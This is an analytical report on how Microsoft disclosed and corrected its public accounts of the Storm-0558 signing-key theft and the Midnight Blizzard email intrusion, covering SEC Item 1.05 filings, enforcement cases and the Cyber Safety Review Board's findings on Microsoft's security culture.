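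This caution is defensible, since Microsoft's early guess of ordinary token theft had already misled the NCSC. But Microsoft could have told CISA what it had observed and said which explanations were still guesses. The delay probably hurt CISA less than it would have hurt an agency with no other source of information, because CISA already had staff at the State Department when the intrusion was discovered.

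## September 2023 to March 2024: the crash-dump explanation and its correction

On September 6, 2023, eight weeks after its first statements, Microsoft published an account of how Storm-0558 had probably obtained the 2016 key. According to the post, a computer had crashed, and a copy of its memory containing the key had been moved from a protected network to a place the hackers could reach. Microsoft soon realized it had no evidence that any such copy had contained the key, but it did not correct the post until March 12, 2024.

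### The route that Microsoft described

Microsoft keeps its signing keys in an isolated production network, where employees need dedicated accounts and secure workstations and cannot use email or browse the web. They do their ordinary work on the corporate network, which allows both and is easier to break into. Keys should never leave the production network. In the September post, Microsoft explained how the 2016 key had got out:

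1. In April 2021, a system that signed tokens for personal accounts crashed. It saved a crash dump, the record of its memory.
2. Crash dumps should leave out secrets such as keys. This one included the key because of a race condition, a flaw that takes effect only when events happen in a particular order.
3. Microsoft's systems did not notice the key in the file.
4. Microsoft believed the file contained no keys and moved it to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where engineers investigate software faults. A scanner that searches for stray keys and passwords missed the key there too.
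5. Storm-0558 took over the corporate account of an engineer who had access to the debugging environment.
6. The hackers took the key from the crash dump.

In TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft*, a Microsoft spokesperson added that the hackers had got into the engineer's account with token-stealing malware. The company would not say whether they had taken anything else from the debugging environment. Microsoft's post did not mention Affirmed Networks, the acquired company from which the engineer had apparently come.

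TechTarget also asked whether a vulnerability in a Microsoft product had caused the race condition. The spokesperson said it had not, and explained that "issue" in the post meant problems such as misconfigurations and operator errors. This is an odd description of a race condition, which is normally a programming error.

The crash-dump explanation was plausible. Storm-0558 had access to the corporate network between April and August 2021, which gave it time to find a file that arrived there after an April crash. The explanation required only ordinary mistakes, not a malicious insider or an attacker with a quantum computer. It also explained how a key could leave a signing system where, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft had found no sign of a break-in.

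### What the post presented as fact

Microsoft marked only the last step, the hackers taking the key, as an inference. It acknowledged that it had no logs of this because it had not kept logs from that time, and called this route "the most probable mechanism."

Microsoft's post presents everything before the theft as established. It introduces the crash with the words "Our investigation found" and the transfer of the file with "We found." It states four times, without qualification, that the key was in the crash dump. As The Stack later pointed out, the caveat about logs suggested that Microsoft lacked evidence only of the theft, not of the crash dump or the key inside it.

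Microsoft had no evidence that the key had ever been in a crash dump. The Board concluded that the company had only theorized that such a leak was technically feasible "in the 2016 timeframe." The September post dated the crash to April 2021, and the Board does not explain the discrepancy.

Microsoft also wrote that its technical investigation had "concluded," but it went on investigating. It did not tell readers that the crash dump was one of many theories.

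Microsoft added a note in parentheses after five of the failures it described, saying it had corrected the issue. Two of these notes concerned the missing check that had let a consumer key open work mail. That flaw certainly existed, and the hackers had used it. The other three concerned the race condition, the failure to notice the key in the crash dump, and the scanner's failure.

Microsoft may well have fixed three real weaknesses, which would be useful whatever the hackers did, but the fixes do not show that Storm-0558 had used those weaknesses. Together, the notes gave the impression that Microsoft had traced the hackers' whole route and closed it.

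Journalists read the post that way. TechTarget reported that Microsoft had "confirmed" the theft of the key from its own network, and counted six security mistakes that Microsoft had addressed. The article quoted the caveat about the missing logs, but its reporter had no way to know that the evidence for the earlier steps was missing too.

### What the addendum changed

On March 12, 2024, Microsoft added a correction, the March addendum, above the September post and left the original text in place. The table compares the two.

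| September post | March addendum |
|---|---|
| A signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump. | Does not say whether this happened. |
| A race condition let the key into the crash dump. | The race condition did not affect whether the key could be in the crash dump. It affected whether the crash dump could leave the secure environment. |
| The crash dump contained the key. | Microsoft has not found a crash dump containing the key. |
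| Microsoft moved the crash dump to the corporate network, consistent with its standard process. | The process did not prohibit such a move at the time, so it could have happened. It does now. |
| The scanner missed the key, and Microsoft has corrected this. | Scanning technology has limitations, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them. |
| The hackers most probably took the key from the crash dump, through the engineer's account. | The leading hypothesis is that operational errors let key material leave the secure environment, and that the hackers reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. |
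| The technical investigation has concluded. | The investigations are ongoing. |

Microsoft's central correction was that it had not found a crash dump containing the key. It may have examined the April 2021 file and found no key in it, which would be evidence against the theory. Or the file may no longer exist, which would only leave the theory unproven. Microsoft has not said which is the case.

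In September, Microsoft had used the race condition to explain why a crash dump that should have left out secrets contained a key. Once it withdrew that explanation, it had none for how the key could have got into a crash dump. The first improvement listed at the end of the September post is a fix for the race condition "that allowed the signing key to be present in crash dumps," but according to the addendum, the race condition did not allow this.

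Microsoft's leading hypothesis had become much more general, although Microsoft listed it under the heading of what "hasn't changed." It still included the engineer's account and the debugging environment but not the crash dump, so it would cover almost any stray copy of the key. It is also harder to disprove than the September version because it doesn't specify a file to look for. The Board reported that Microsoft no longer considered the crash-dump theory more probable than the others.

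In *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's 'Cascade of Security Failures' + Supply Chain Compromises*, Uren (2024) argued that the crash-dump explanation had gone from "most probable" to "theoretically possible," and that Microsoft seemed attached to it even as it became less likely. "Theoretically possible" fits the evidence. Uren also wrote that most of the statements in the September post were incorrect. That is too strong if it includes the half of the post about the mail flaw, which Microsoft has never withdrawn and which largely agrees with the Board's account.

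The addendum makes the original September post sound more cautious than it was. In it, Microsoft wrote that the post had said the hackers' access "may have resulted" from a crash dump. Microsoft also wrote that by calling the transfer consistent with its standard process, it had "intended to indicate" only that the rules did not forbid it. But the post presented the transfer as something Microsoft had found to have happened, so a reader could not have taken it as a remark about what the rules allowed.

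The addendum is at least clear on the main point, and it appears at the top of the post. But it did not reach everyone who had read the original story. TechTarget added a note about it to its article on April 3, three weeks after the addendum appeared and one day after the government released the Board's report.

### The 188 days between post and correction

Nearly everything known about the delay comes from the Board, which questioned Microsoft about it repeatedly. Microsoft has not disputed the Board's account. *A Cascade of Security Failures* (2025), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a June 2024 hearing, includes a prepared statement in which Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepted responsibility for every issue the Board had raised.

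The Board gives this sequence:

- **Soon after September 6, 2023:** Microsoft realized that statements in the post were inaccurate. The Board gives no exact date.
- **November 2023:** Microsoft told the Board that it had found no evidence of a crash dump containing the key. It was considering a new or updated post but had not made any decisions. It also said that its findings about the number of customers affected, and about the depth and timing of the intrusion, had not changed.
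- **Early in the review:** Microsoft told the Board that it believed the errors were "not material."
- **In an undated written answer:** Microsoft declined to describe how it was considering an update, because this would reveal information covered by attorney-client privilege. It would decide whether to update the post once the investigation was complete.
- **March 5, 2024:** Microsoft wrote to the Board that it intended to publish an update "in the near future."
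- **March 12, 2024:** Microsoft published the addendum.

The Board's report is dated March 20, eight days after the correction.

Microsoft therefore knew of the error for at least four months, and probably longer, before it told the public. In November 2023, the month it admitted the error to the Board, it announced the Secure Future Initiative, its company-wide security program. The addendum opens by citing that program's commitment to "transparency and trust."

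The Board's questions probably sped up the correction. Microsoft published it a week after answering the last of them and shortly before a critical report would have revealed the error anyway. Microsoft might eventually have corrected the post without this pressure. The Board reports in one passage that Microsoft already intended in November to publish an update soon, although this is hard to reconcile with the statement that Microsoft had not made any decisions.

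The privilege argument is weak. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and its lawyers about legal advice, which may well include Microsoft's discussions about updating the post, but it doesn't protect the underlying facts. Microsoft had already told the Board that it had found no crash dump containing the key, and it could have told the public the same without revealing legal advice. Microsoft's use of the argument suggests that lawyers took part in the decision, although their advice is not public.

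Microsoft published the correction while the investigation was still going on, although its written answer had suggested it would wait until the investigation finished. It could therefore have published the correction earlier.

Whether the errors were material depends on who was relying on the post. Microsoft may have been right if it meant "material" as securities law does, since a new explanation for a theft with the same known victims might not have changed many investors' decisions. But the Board was concerned with customers, who had to judge whether Microsoft's cloud was safe to use.

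### Why an unknown cause is a greater risk

The Board wrote that losing a signing key is serious, but that losing one "through unknown means is far more significant" because the provider then does not know how the hackers got in or whether it has fixed the vulnerability they used.

Suppose that an invented foreign ministry read the September post in October 2023, while deciding whether to keep its diplomatic mail in Exchange Online. According to the post, one accident in April 2021 had exposed the key, the hackers had most probably taken it through an engineer's account, and Microsoft had since corrected the faults that let the key out. The ministry could reasonably have treated the theft as a closed case. Had it known that Microsoft could not explain the theft, it would have had more to worry about:

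- The hole might still be open. Microsoft had replaced its keys, but hackers could perhaps steal a new one by the same route.
- The hackers might have taken other keys or sensitive data along with the 2016 key.
- The hackers might have had the key for much longer, or for a much shorter time, than Microsoft believed. The ministry would not know how far back to look for forged logins in its own applications.

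The ministry could have acted on this by, for example, moving its most sensitive mail elsewhere, paying for fuller logs or demanding more evidence from Microsoft before renewing its contract.

A provider can still reduce the danger of another theft without knowing how the first one happened. Microsoft had replaced its consumer keys and protected the new ones better, and it was working through 46 hypotheses about the theft to block each suspected method.

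But nobody could check whether these precautions covered the route the hackers had used, and customers did not know about this doubt. The Board complained that customers lacked facts they needed to assess their risk. It did not name any customer that made a worse decision because of the September post, but its complaint is justified whether or not anyone can trace a loss to the error.

### Smith's defense before Congress

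Smith defended the delay on June 13, 2024, in testimony before the House Committee on Homeland Security. Miller (2024) published the exchanges in *TRANSCRIPT* for Tech Policy Press, a news and commentary site.

Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, asked why Microsoft had taken six months to update the post. Smith answered that this part of the Board's report had surprised him most and that he had asked his staff the same question. They told him that a hypothesis about the cause had changed, but not in a way that would give anyone "useful or actionable information." He added that Microsoft had published the original post and four updates.

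Higgins replied that he did not accept this as "thoroughly honest." Smith said he had told his colleagues the same thing. When Eric Swalwell, a California Democrat, asked what Microsoft would do differently, Smith conceded that four updates had been "at least one time too few" and that the company should work harder to "over communicate."

Smith was right that the correction did not require customers to install or reset anything, and Microsoft also told them in the addendum that they did not need to take any action. But customers also use such posts to decide how far to trust a provider, as the invented ministry would have done. Microsoft evidently thought an explanation of the theft would be useful to them in September 2023, since it published one, and it is hard to see why the failure of that explanation was not worth publishing too.

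Smith's description of the change is also inaccurate. He told Higgins that a hypothesis had changed, but Microsoft's addendum said its leading hypothesis had not changed. The important change was that Microsoft turned out never to have found a crash dump containing the key, although the September post had presented one as a finding.

The number of updates also does not support Smith's case. The September post shows only one dated update, the March addendum. Smith may have been counting small edits, or revisions to Microsoft's other posts about the intrusion. If Microsoft did revise the September post several times before March 2024, it passed up several chances to correct it.

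Caution would be a better defense. Microsoft was still investigating, its early guess about token theft had already misled British investigators, and a second wrong explanation would have further damaged its credibility. The known harm to customers had not grown. Microsoft had also been open with the Board since November, so at least one part of the government knew about the error.

These are good reasons for not publishing a new theory, but they don't justify leaving the old one in place, because Microsoft could have withdrawn it without offering another. The March 2024 addendum said that Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. That was already true in November 2023, and Microsoft could have added it to the post then and said that it was still looking for the cause.

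### What is known about the theft in late 2026

Microsoft has not publicly established how or when Storm-0558 obtained the key. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Bennie Thompson, its senior Democrat, said at the June 2024 hearing that this was still unknown.

Smith nevertheless spoke at the same hearing as if the date were settled. Dale Strong, a Republican from Alabama, asked about the danger of hackers going unnoticed in Microsoft's network for so long. In Miller's transcript, Smith answers that some people had assumed the hackers had access for two years because they acquired the key in 2021. He thought they had stored it until they were ready, knowing that Microsoft would probably discover them soon after they used it. He may be right, but Microsoft had no direct evidence that the key was stolen in 2021. Less than three months earlier, the Board had concluded that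 the company did not know the date.

Later statements have added little. When Microsoft published its first progress report on the Secure Future Initiative in September 2024, TechTarget reported that the investigation into the theft was still going on. Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, describes improvements against the methods "that we suspect the actor used," which implies that the company still had no proof.

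In June 2026, the September post still showed no updates after March 12, 2024, although Microsoft had promised there to publish any further findings relevant to customers. Microsoft does not mention the theft in its online summary of its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). BTW Media's undated commentary, *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure*, also describes the route as unknown in the public record, but its only evidence comes from the Board and Microsoft's posts.

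A full account of how the key was stolen now looks unlikely, though Microsoft may know more than it has published and has not announced that the investigation is over. According to the Board, by the time the State Department first called in June 2023, the company no longer had the logs or other forensic data it needed to determine how and when the theft happened. Its remaining hope was to find a stray copy of the key on its network. Such a copy would show one place from which the hackers could have taken the key, but without logs Microsoft could not prove that they had taken it from there.

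## January to March 2024: the Midnight Blizzard filings

On January 12, 2024, while Microsoft was still considering whether to correct the September post, its security team discovered another state intrusion, this one in the company's own email. Midnight Blizzard, the hacking group of Russia's foreign intelligence service (SVR), had been reading the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff since late November 2023. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion a week later in a securities filing and a blog post. On March 8 it updated both because the hackers had used information from the emails to get into source code and internal systems.

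### How a test account led to executives' mail

The hackers got in by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts instead of many passwords on one. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024), published on January 25, they avoided detection by targeting a limited number of accounts, making few attempts on each and routing the traffic through internet addresses that ordinary households also use. They eventually guessed the password of an account that was in an old test tenant and did not require a second factor.

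The hackers got from the test account to executives' mailboxes through an old test application that could open data in Microsoft's corporate systems without a person logging in each time. They took over the application, then created more applications of their own and a new user account to approve them. They used the test application to give their own applications a role that allows access to mailboxes. Microsoft doesn't explain why a test application still had such powerful permissions.

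The hackers at first looked for information about Midnight Blizzard itself, presumably to learn what Microsoft knew about them. Microsoft found the hackers by reviewing mail logs, using a kind of audit logging it had made available to more customers the year before.

### What Item 1.05 requires

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what listed companies tell investors, adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K in July 2023. The rule took effect on December 18, according to IR-OS's *SEC 8-K Item 1.05*, a month before Microsoft used it.

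A company must file within four business days of deciding that a cybersecurity incident is material. In the release that adopted the rule, the SEC (2023) explained that it counted from the decision rather than the discovery because companies usually can't judge an incident's importance on the day they discover it.

A company could abuse this by putting off the decision, so the rule requires it to decide "without unreasonable delay." The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay include postponing a board committee's meeting past the usual time, rewriting incident procedures to slow the decision, and waiting for a complete investigation when the company already knows that hackers have reached its most important systems.

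The filing must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its material impact or likely impact on the company. The SEC's original proposal would also have made companies report whether the incident was continuing, whether anyone had stolen data and whether the company had repaired the damage. The SEC dropped these requirements after companies objected that such details would help attackers.

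The SEC declined to set a financial threshold for impact, which it said can include harm to a company's reputation or customer relations. When in doubt, the SEC said, companies should inform investors.

If a company doesn't yet have information that the rule requires, it must say in its filing what is missing, then file an amendment, the 8-K/A, within four business days of getting the information. It doesn't have to report every new finding, but the SEC reminded companies that they may have a separate duty to correct a statement that was untrue when they made it.

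The attorney general can delay a filing for up to 30 days if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and can extend the delay by up to another 30. In extraordinary cases, the attorney general can add up to 60 more days, but only on national-security grounds. Nothing suggests that Microsoft sought a delay over Midnight Blizzard, although a foreign intelligence service was behind the intrusion.

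The SEC wrote that Item 1.05 serves investors rather than regulators or the people a breach affects. A company can therefore comply fully and still leave out what its customers most need to know.

### The filing of January 19

Microsoft filed at 4:39 p.m. on Friday, January 19, after the stock market had closed, according to Board Cybersecurity's *2024-01-19 MICROSOFT CORP Cybersecurity Incident* (2024). Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024) dates the reported event to January 17, which is probably when the company decided to file. The deadline would then have been four business days later, on January 23, so Microsoft filed well within it. The filing would have been on time even if the four days had run from the discovery on January 12, because there was a public holiday in between.

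The text under Item 1.05 is a single paragraph, apart from a standard legal warning. Microsoft first reports that the hackers had got into "a very small percentage" of employee email accounts and taken information. The company employed about 221,000 people in mid-2023, so even a tenth of one percent would have been more than 200 mailboxes. The percentage is also a poor measure of the damage, since the hackers had chosen whose mail to read. But Microsoft did disclose that the victims included senior leaders and security staff, and it marked the whole description as preliminary.

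Microsoft then reported that it had removed the hackers' access "to the email accounts" on or about January 13. Losing that access did not stop them from using what they had already copied, a danger Microsoft didn't mention in the filing. It wrote that it was still examining the stolen information and investigating the extent of the incident.

Microsoft filed under the heading "Material Cybersecurity Incidents" but ended its account of the incident by saying that it had not had a material impact on the company's operations, and that the company had not yet determined whether a material effect on its finances was reasonably likely. Microsoft did not call the incident material or explain why it might be. Board Cybersecurity, which tracks such filings, lists the incident's materiality as "Unknown."

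The heading and the text can be reconciled, because an incident can be material if it harms a company's reputation, even if it never affects earnings. A company that sells security to governments could suffer that harm when a hostile intelligence service reads its executives' email. But CNBC's report that day suggests another explanation. A Microsoft spokesperson said the company did not believe the attack had had a material impact but wanted to honor the spirit of the new rule, which would make the filing effectively voluntary.

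The SEC wanted investors to learn why management had concluded that an incident was material, but Microsoft gave no such reason.

### The blog post attached to it

Microsoft put most of the useful information in a blog post attached to the filing as an exhibit. In it, Microsoft named Midnight Blizzard and described the password spray and the test account. Microsoft first disclosed that the account had lacked multifactor authentication in its guidance of January 25.

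Microsoft filed the paragraph under Item 1.05, which exposes the company to liability to investors under Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act. It only "furnished" the blog post, which avoids Section 18 liability but is still subject to the general ban on securities fraud. The SEC had refused to let companies furnish Item 1.05 disclosures because it thought filing would make them more accurate.

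Microsoft wrote in the blog post that there was "no evidence" to date that the hackers had any access to customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. The filed paragraph does not include this statement.

Microsoft had been investigating for one week. It did not describe what it had searched, so a reader could not tell whether investigators had checked the source code repositories thoroughly or hadn't come across anything yet. The only warning was the phrase "to date." Robison (2024), in *Microsoft says senior leadership team emails accessed in 'nation-state' hack*, left that phrase out when quoting the sentence in Fortune within the hour, starting instead at "There is no evidence."

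Microsoft also denied in the post that the attack resulted from a vulnerability in its products or services. That may be right if "vulnerability" means a flaw in code, but Microsoft had left an old account without a second authentication factor and an old application with access to its corporate environment. Robison noted that the company had said in 2021 that it was auditing unused privileged accounts. She also quoted Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne, who thought Microsoft owed the public a much more detailed description. Six days later, Microsoft published guidance with much of that detail, along with search queries that other organizations could run on their own logs.

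### What had changed by March 8

Seven weeks after the first filing, Microsoft reported in an amendment, *Form 8-K/A* (2024), that the hackers were using information from the stolen mail "to gain, or attempt to gain," access to source code repositories and internal systems. In a blog post the same day, Microsoft (2024) confirmed that they had accessed some of these repositories and systems. An investor who read only the amendment could not be sure that any attempt had succeeded.

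| Subject | January 19 | March 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Blog: no evidence of access "to date" | Filing: the hackers gained or tried to gain access. Blog: they had access to some repositories |
| The attack | Filing: Microsoft had removed the hackers' access to the mailboxes | Filing: the attack was continuing, and further unauthorized access might occur |
| Customers | Blog: no evidence of access to customer environments | Blog: no evidence of a compromise of customer-facing systems that Microsoft hosts, but some stolen emails contained customers' secrets |
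| AI and production systems | Blog: no evidence of access | Neither document mentions them by name |
| Finances | Filing: not yet determined "whether" a material effect was likely | Filing: not yet determined "that" a material effect was likely |

The change in the customer line matters more than it appears to, because Microsoft's new assurance covered only systems that Microsoft hosted. Customers had emailed the company "secrets", meaning passwords, keys and other credentials, which someone could use to enter systems that the customers ran themselves. Such a break-in would not contradict the assurance. Microsoft disclosed in the same post that it was contacting customers as it found their secrets in the stolen mail, but the filed text left this out.

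Microsoft's silence about AI systems in March is harder to interpret. The company may have had nothing new to report, or it may no longer have wanted to repeat its January assurance. The term "internal systems" could cover almost anything, so readers had less certainty about the security of Microsoft's AI work than they'd had in January.

In February the hackers also increased the volume of some parts of the attack, including password sprays, to as much as ten times what Microsoft had seen in January.

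This does not prove that the January assurance was false when Microsoft gave it. Microsoft wrote that it had seen the new evidence "in recent weeks" and had reached its conclusion since the first filing. It did not say when the hackers accessed the source code. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024) dated the access to January, but it may have happened after January 19.

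Outsiders also cannot tell whether the amendment was on time. The rule allowed Microsoft four business days after it determined a missing material fact. "In recent weeks" sounds longer than that, but a company can gather evidence for a while before it is confident of what the evidence means.

### What federal agencies and other customers learned later

The government disclosed some of the most serious consequences. CISA issued Emergency Directive 24-02 to civilian agencies on April 2, 2024, and published it on April 11. The hackers had taken correspondence between agencies and Microsoft, which CISA called a "grave and unacceptable risk." Agencies had to work out what was in the stolen messages and replace any credentials the hackers might have obtained from them.

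In late June, more than five months after Microsoft discovered the intrusion, Bloomberg reported that the company was still notifying other customers whose correspondence the hackers had taken. Some already knew of the theft and were getting more detail, while others were learning of it for the first time.

In January Microsoft had promised to notify customers "if any action is required." That rule is sensible when hackers enter one customer's account, because the provider can see what they did there, but it works badly for stolen correspondence. The customer may be the only one who can recognize that an attachment describes its network, or that a phrase in an old support request is a password still in use, and it can't check for these things if it doesn't know about the theft.

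Microsoft could have warned everyone in January that the stolen mail might include messages from customers, since it knew whose mailboxes the hackers had entered. The warning would have been vague, and many recipients would have had nothing to fear, but administrators could have started replacing credentials sent by email without waiting for Microsoft to find them.

As of mid-July 2024, when Board Cybersecurity last updated its record, Microsoft had not amended its securities filing again after these notices. Microsoft had written in March that it might send further updates directly to customers or post them on its blogs, so investors had to follow several channels to learn how far the intrusion reached.

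### Whether a hedge that fails is candid

Microsoft's January statements were more candid than its September post, which presented a theory as a finding and went uncorrected for 188 days. In January Microsoft disclosed the intrusion before it was certain of the facts, called its analysis preliminary, and acknowledged that it did not know the intrusion's extent. After 49 days it replaced that account with one that made the company look worse.

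The main objection is that "no evidence" is reassuring only after a thorough search of good logs, and Microsoft gave readers no way to tell whether it had done one. An invented example of a clearer statement is, "We have searched the access records of our source code repositories since November and found no sign of the hackers. We have not finished reading the stolen mail, which may contain passwords." This wording is just as cautious, and it would have alerted readers to the risk that later materialized. It would also have revealed little to the hackers, who already had the mail.

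Microsoft may not have been able to write the first of those sentences truthfully after a week. If so, it would have done better to leave source code and AI systems out of the post until it had checked them. Listing four important things the hackers had apparently not touched made the preliminary findings sound reassuring.

The March documents also fail to identify the earlier statements they replace. Microsoft did not mention that its January post had reported no evidence of access to source code, so readers had to find that post and compare the two accounts. The March addendum to the September post, published four days later, was better because it listed what had changed.

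It is unclear how much the new rule contributed to the improvement since 2023. Microsoft took seven days to disclose this intrusion publicly, compared with 25 days after the State Department's call about Storm-0558. The rule gave Microsoft a reason to disclose quickly and to amend its filing. But the Board was questioning Microsoft about the September post at the time, and Midnight Blizzard's method was easier to understand than a forged token. The rule also did not directly cover the sentence about source code, because Microsoft had put it in the part of the filing that it only furnished.

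### Should an immaterial intrusion go under Item 1.05?

Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing five days after Microsoft's. Midnight Blizzard had entered its cloud email and, according to ITPro, the company also reported that the hackers had accessed SharePoint files. It too used Item 1.05 while reporting no material impact on its operations. It had learned of the email intrusion on December 12, 2023, 43 days before it filed. The delay didn't necessarily break the rule, because the four-day deadline runs from when a company decides an incident is material, but it shows how much time can pass before the deadline starts running.

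On May 21, 2024, Erik Gerding, director of the SEC's Division of Corporation Finance, urged companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material, according to Loeb & Loeb's *SEC Director of Corporate Finance Issues Guidance on Disclosure of Cybersecurity*. He pointed them to Item 8.01, which covers voluntary reports of other events, for incidents that were immaterial or not yet assessed. He was concerned that investors would otherwise mistake minor incidents for material ones, or stop paying attention to Item 1.05.

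VComply's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules in 2026* summarizes the SEC's position that a company that considers an incident material but doesn't yet know its impact should file under Item 1.05 and update the filing later. Microsoft's January filing would fit this guidance if the company had judged the intrusion material. If it had not, as its spokesperson indicated, the filing belonged under Item 8.01.

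Many companies now report cyber incidents under headings other than Item 1.05. From December 2023 to early 2025, 54 companies made 80 filings on Form 8-K about cyber incidents, only 26 of them under Item 1.05, according to compliancehub.wiki's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules*. This makes Item 1.05 more informative for investors, but the special duty to amend applies only to filings under that item. A company that reports an incident under Item 8.01 must file again under Item 1.05 if it later finds the incident material. Otherwise, it can leave its first account largely as it is.

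The materiality test also works poorly for very large providers. Microsoft was worth roughly $3 trillion in January 2024, so an intrusion would have to be enormous to change its financial results. Its size also means that a breach exposes more customers. An investor could reasonably disregard an incident that forces dozens of government agencies to replace passwords.

### Penalties for playing down a state intrusion

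In October 2024 the SEC settled with four companies over what they had told investors about intrusions connected to the SolarWinds hack, an earlier campaign by the same Russian service. The disclosures predated Item 1.05, so the SEC relied on older rules against misleading investors. The companies paid about $7 million in total and neither admitted nor denied the findings.

| Company | Penalty | The SEC's complaint |
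|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4 million | Described cyber risks as hypothetical although it knew of two intrusions and the theft of gigabytes of data |
| Avaya | $1 million | Reported access to a limited number of emails but not to at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Knew of the intrusion but described its cyber risks in generic terms |
| Mimecast | $990,000 | Did not disclose what kind of code the hackers took or how many encrypted credentials they accessed |

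Avaya's disclosure is the closest to Microsoft's, because it also concerned email and omitted something else the hackers had reached. But according to the SEC, Avaya already knew about the files when it reported only the emails, whereas no public evidence shows that Microsoft knew on January 19 of any access to source code.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They accused the majority of judging the disclosures in hindsight and of penalizing companies for leaving out details that would not have mattered to investors. They also warned that companies would respond by packing Item 1.05 filings with trivial details or by reporting trivial incidents.

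The dissenters had a point about some details, since an investor can do little with an exact count of files. Their argument is weaker for Unisys. Even without hindsight, it was misleading for the company to describe as a possibility something that had already happened to it twice.

The SEC's most prominent case, brought against SolarWinds and its security chief in October 2023, failed. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims. These included the claims about what the company told investors just after discovering the hack, which he found relied on hindsight and speculation. He let the SEC proceed with its claim over a statement about the quality of its security that SolarWinds had on its website before the hack. The law firm Fenwick (2025) reported that the SEC then dropped the case. It was dropped with prejudice, so the SEC can't bring the same claims again, according to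 Vaquill AI's *SEC cyber disclosure enforcement update* (2026).

Vaquill AI, a software vendor, concludes that companies now run more risk from the security claims on their websites than from their 8-Ks. That fits the judge's ruling, although it does not bind other courts. Under the ruling, a company in Microsoft's position in January 2024 seems unlikely to be penalized merely because later findings are worse, provided its early statement reflects what it knows and acknowledges that the investigation is continuing.

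### Item 1.05 in December 2026

Item 1.05 is still in force, though five banking and securities associations petitioned the SEC to rescind it in May 2025. DLA Piper's *The future of the SEC's cybersecurity disclosure rules* (2025) reports that several members of a House subcommittee had also complained that the rule was ambiguous and its deadlines tight. The associations repeated their request in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), a letter on the SEC's review of its main disclosure rules.

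The associations argue that the rule makes companies report before they understand what has happened. According to a summary of the petition on freewritings.law, shareholders may sue over an early account that turns out to be incomplete, because Item 1.05 disclosures are filed rather than furnished. The associations would prefer companies to report material incidents under Item 8.01 and in their regular reports. If the SEC keeps the rule, they want a narrower definition of a cybersecurity incident.

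Microsoft's filings give this argument some support. The January paragraph was incomplete, and the company put its most informative statements in the exhibit, which carried less liability, as one would expect if fear of lawsuits shapes what companies file. But investors and customers still learned from the early filing that Russian intelligence had obtained email from Microsoft's leaders. If Microsoft had waited until it understood the intrusion, it might have disclosed nothing until March or later.

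Pape (2026), in *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule*, noted in June that the same groups were asking Congress to keep a law that protects confidential sharing of threat information. The two positions are consistent because the associations want to tell the authorities about attacks without telling the public. The SEC already allows this to some extent, since warning other companies or the government does not by itself trigger a filing.

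The SEC does not appear to have proposed repealing Item 1.05. Its chair, Paul Atkins, wants to cut back disclosure that he considers immaterial, and in November the SEC (2026) proposed changes to the rules on executive pay. When the SEC adopted the cyber rules in 2023, Uyeda objected that they created duties that exist for no other topic, and SIFMA quotes him in its letter. The rule could therefore change in 2027, though the banks have been asking for a change since May 2025.

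A separate law from 2022, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, will require companies in important sectors to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. According to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, the requirement had not taken effect in November 2026, when the rule to implement it was awaiting White House review. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, cites a government count of 22 federal agencies that already have reporting requirements, only three of which accept another agency's form. He thinks officials should first decide what each report is for.

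Reports under the new law will be confidential, and the government may publish their contents only in anonymized form. They could help CISA warn federal agencies sooner than it did in April 2024, but other customers would not learn from them which provider was breached. If the SEC repealed Item 1.05, those customers would depend even more on what a provider chose to disclose in its blog posts.

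## April 2024: what the Board concluded about Microsoft's security culture

The Board dated its report on the Storm-0558 intrusion March 20, 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security released it on April 2, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The Board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion, and that the company's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul. The evidence that the intrusion was preventable is strong, but the finding about culture needs a longer argument because it uses a handful of particular mistakes to draw a conclusion about how a company of more than 220,000 people set its priorities.

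### Whom the Board consulted

The Cyber Safety Review Board consulted 20 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments, Congressman Bacon's office, the FBI, the National Security Agency, Britain's NCSC, and security companies such as Wiz and CrowdStrike. It also questioned Amazon, Google, IBM, and Oracle, which compete with Microsoft in cloud services.

Microsoft briefed the Board from November 2023 and answered written questions. In a Lawfare interview, Pell, Silvers and Patja's *DHS Under Secretary Robert Silvers on the CSRB's Report* (2024), the Board's chair, Robert Silvers, said he thought the company had answered every question as well as it could. Members could see classified intelligence where it was relevant, but Silvers said the vast majority of what the Board had considered in its three reviews was unclassified.

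### The seven grounds

The Board gave seven reasons for calling Microsoft's security culture inadequate:

1. Microsoft made a series of avoidable errors that allowed the intrusion to succeed.
2. It did not detect the theft of its signing key, and depended on a customer to notice something odd.
3. Other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.
4. In 2021 it let an employee of a newly acquired company connect a laptop to its corporate network without detecting that hackers had compromised it.
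5. It did not correct its inaccurate public statements about the intrusion in good time.
6. Another state's hackers got into its corporate email, source code and internal systems, as it disclosed from January 2024.
7. Its products are so widespread and so important that it must show the highest standards of security, accountability and transparency.

The seventh item is a standard rather than evidence about Microsoft's conduct, and it explains why the Board judged the company so strictly. A small software firm might be excused for failing to retire an old key, but Microsoft has more than a billion customers, including governments.

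### Which safeguards would have mattered

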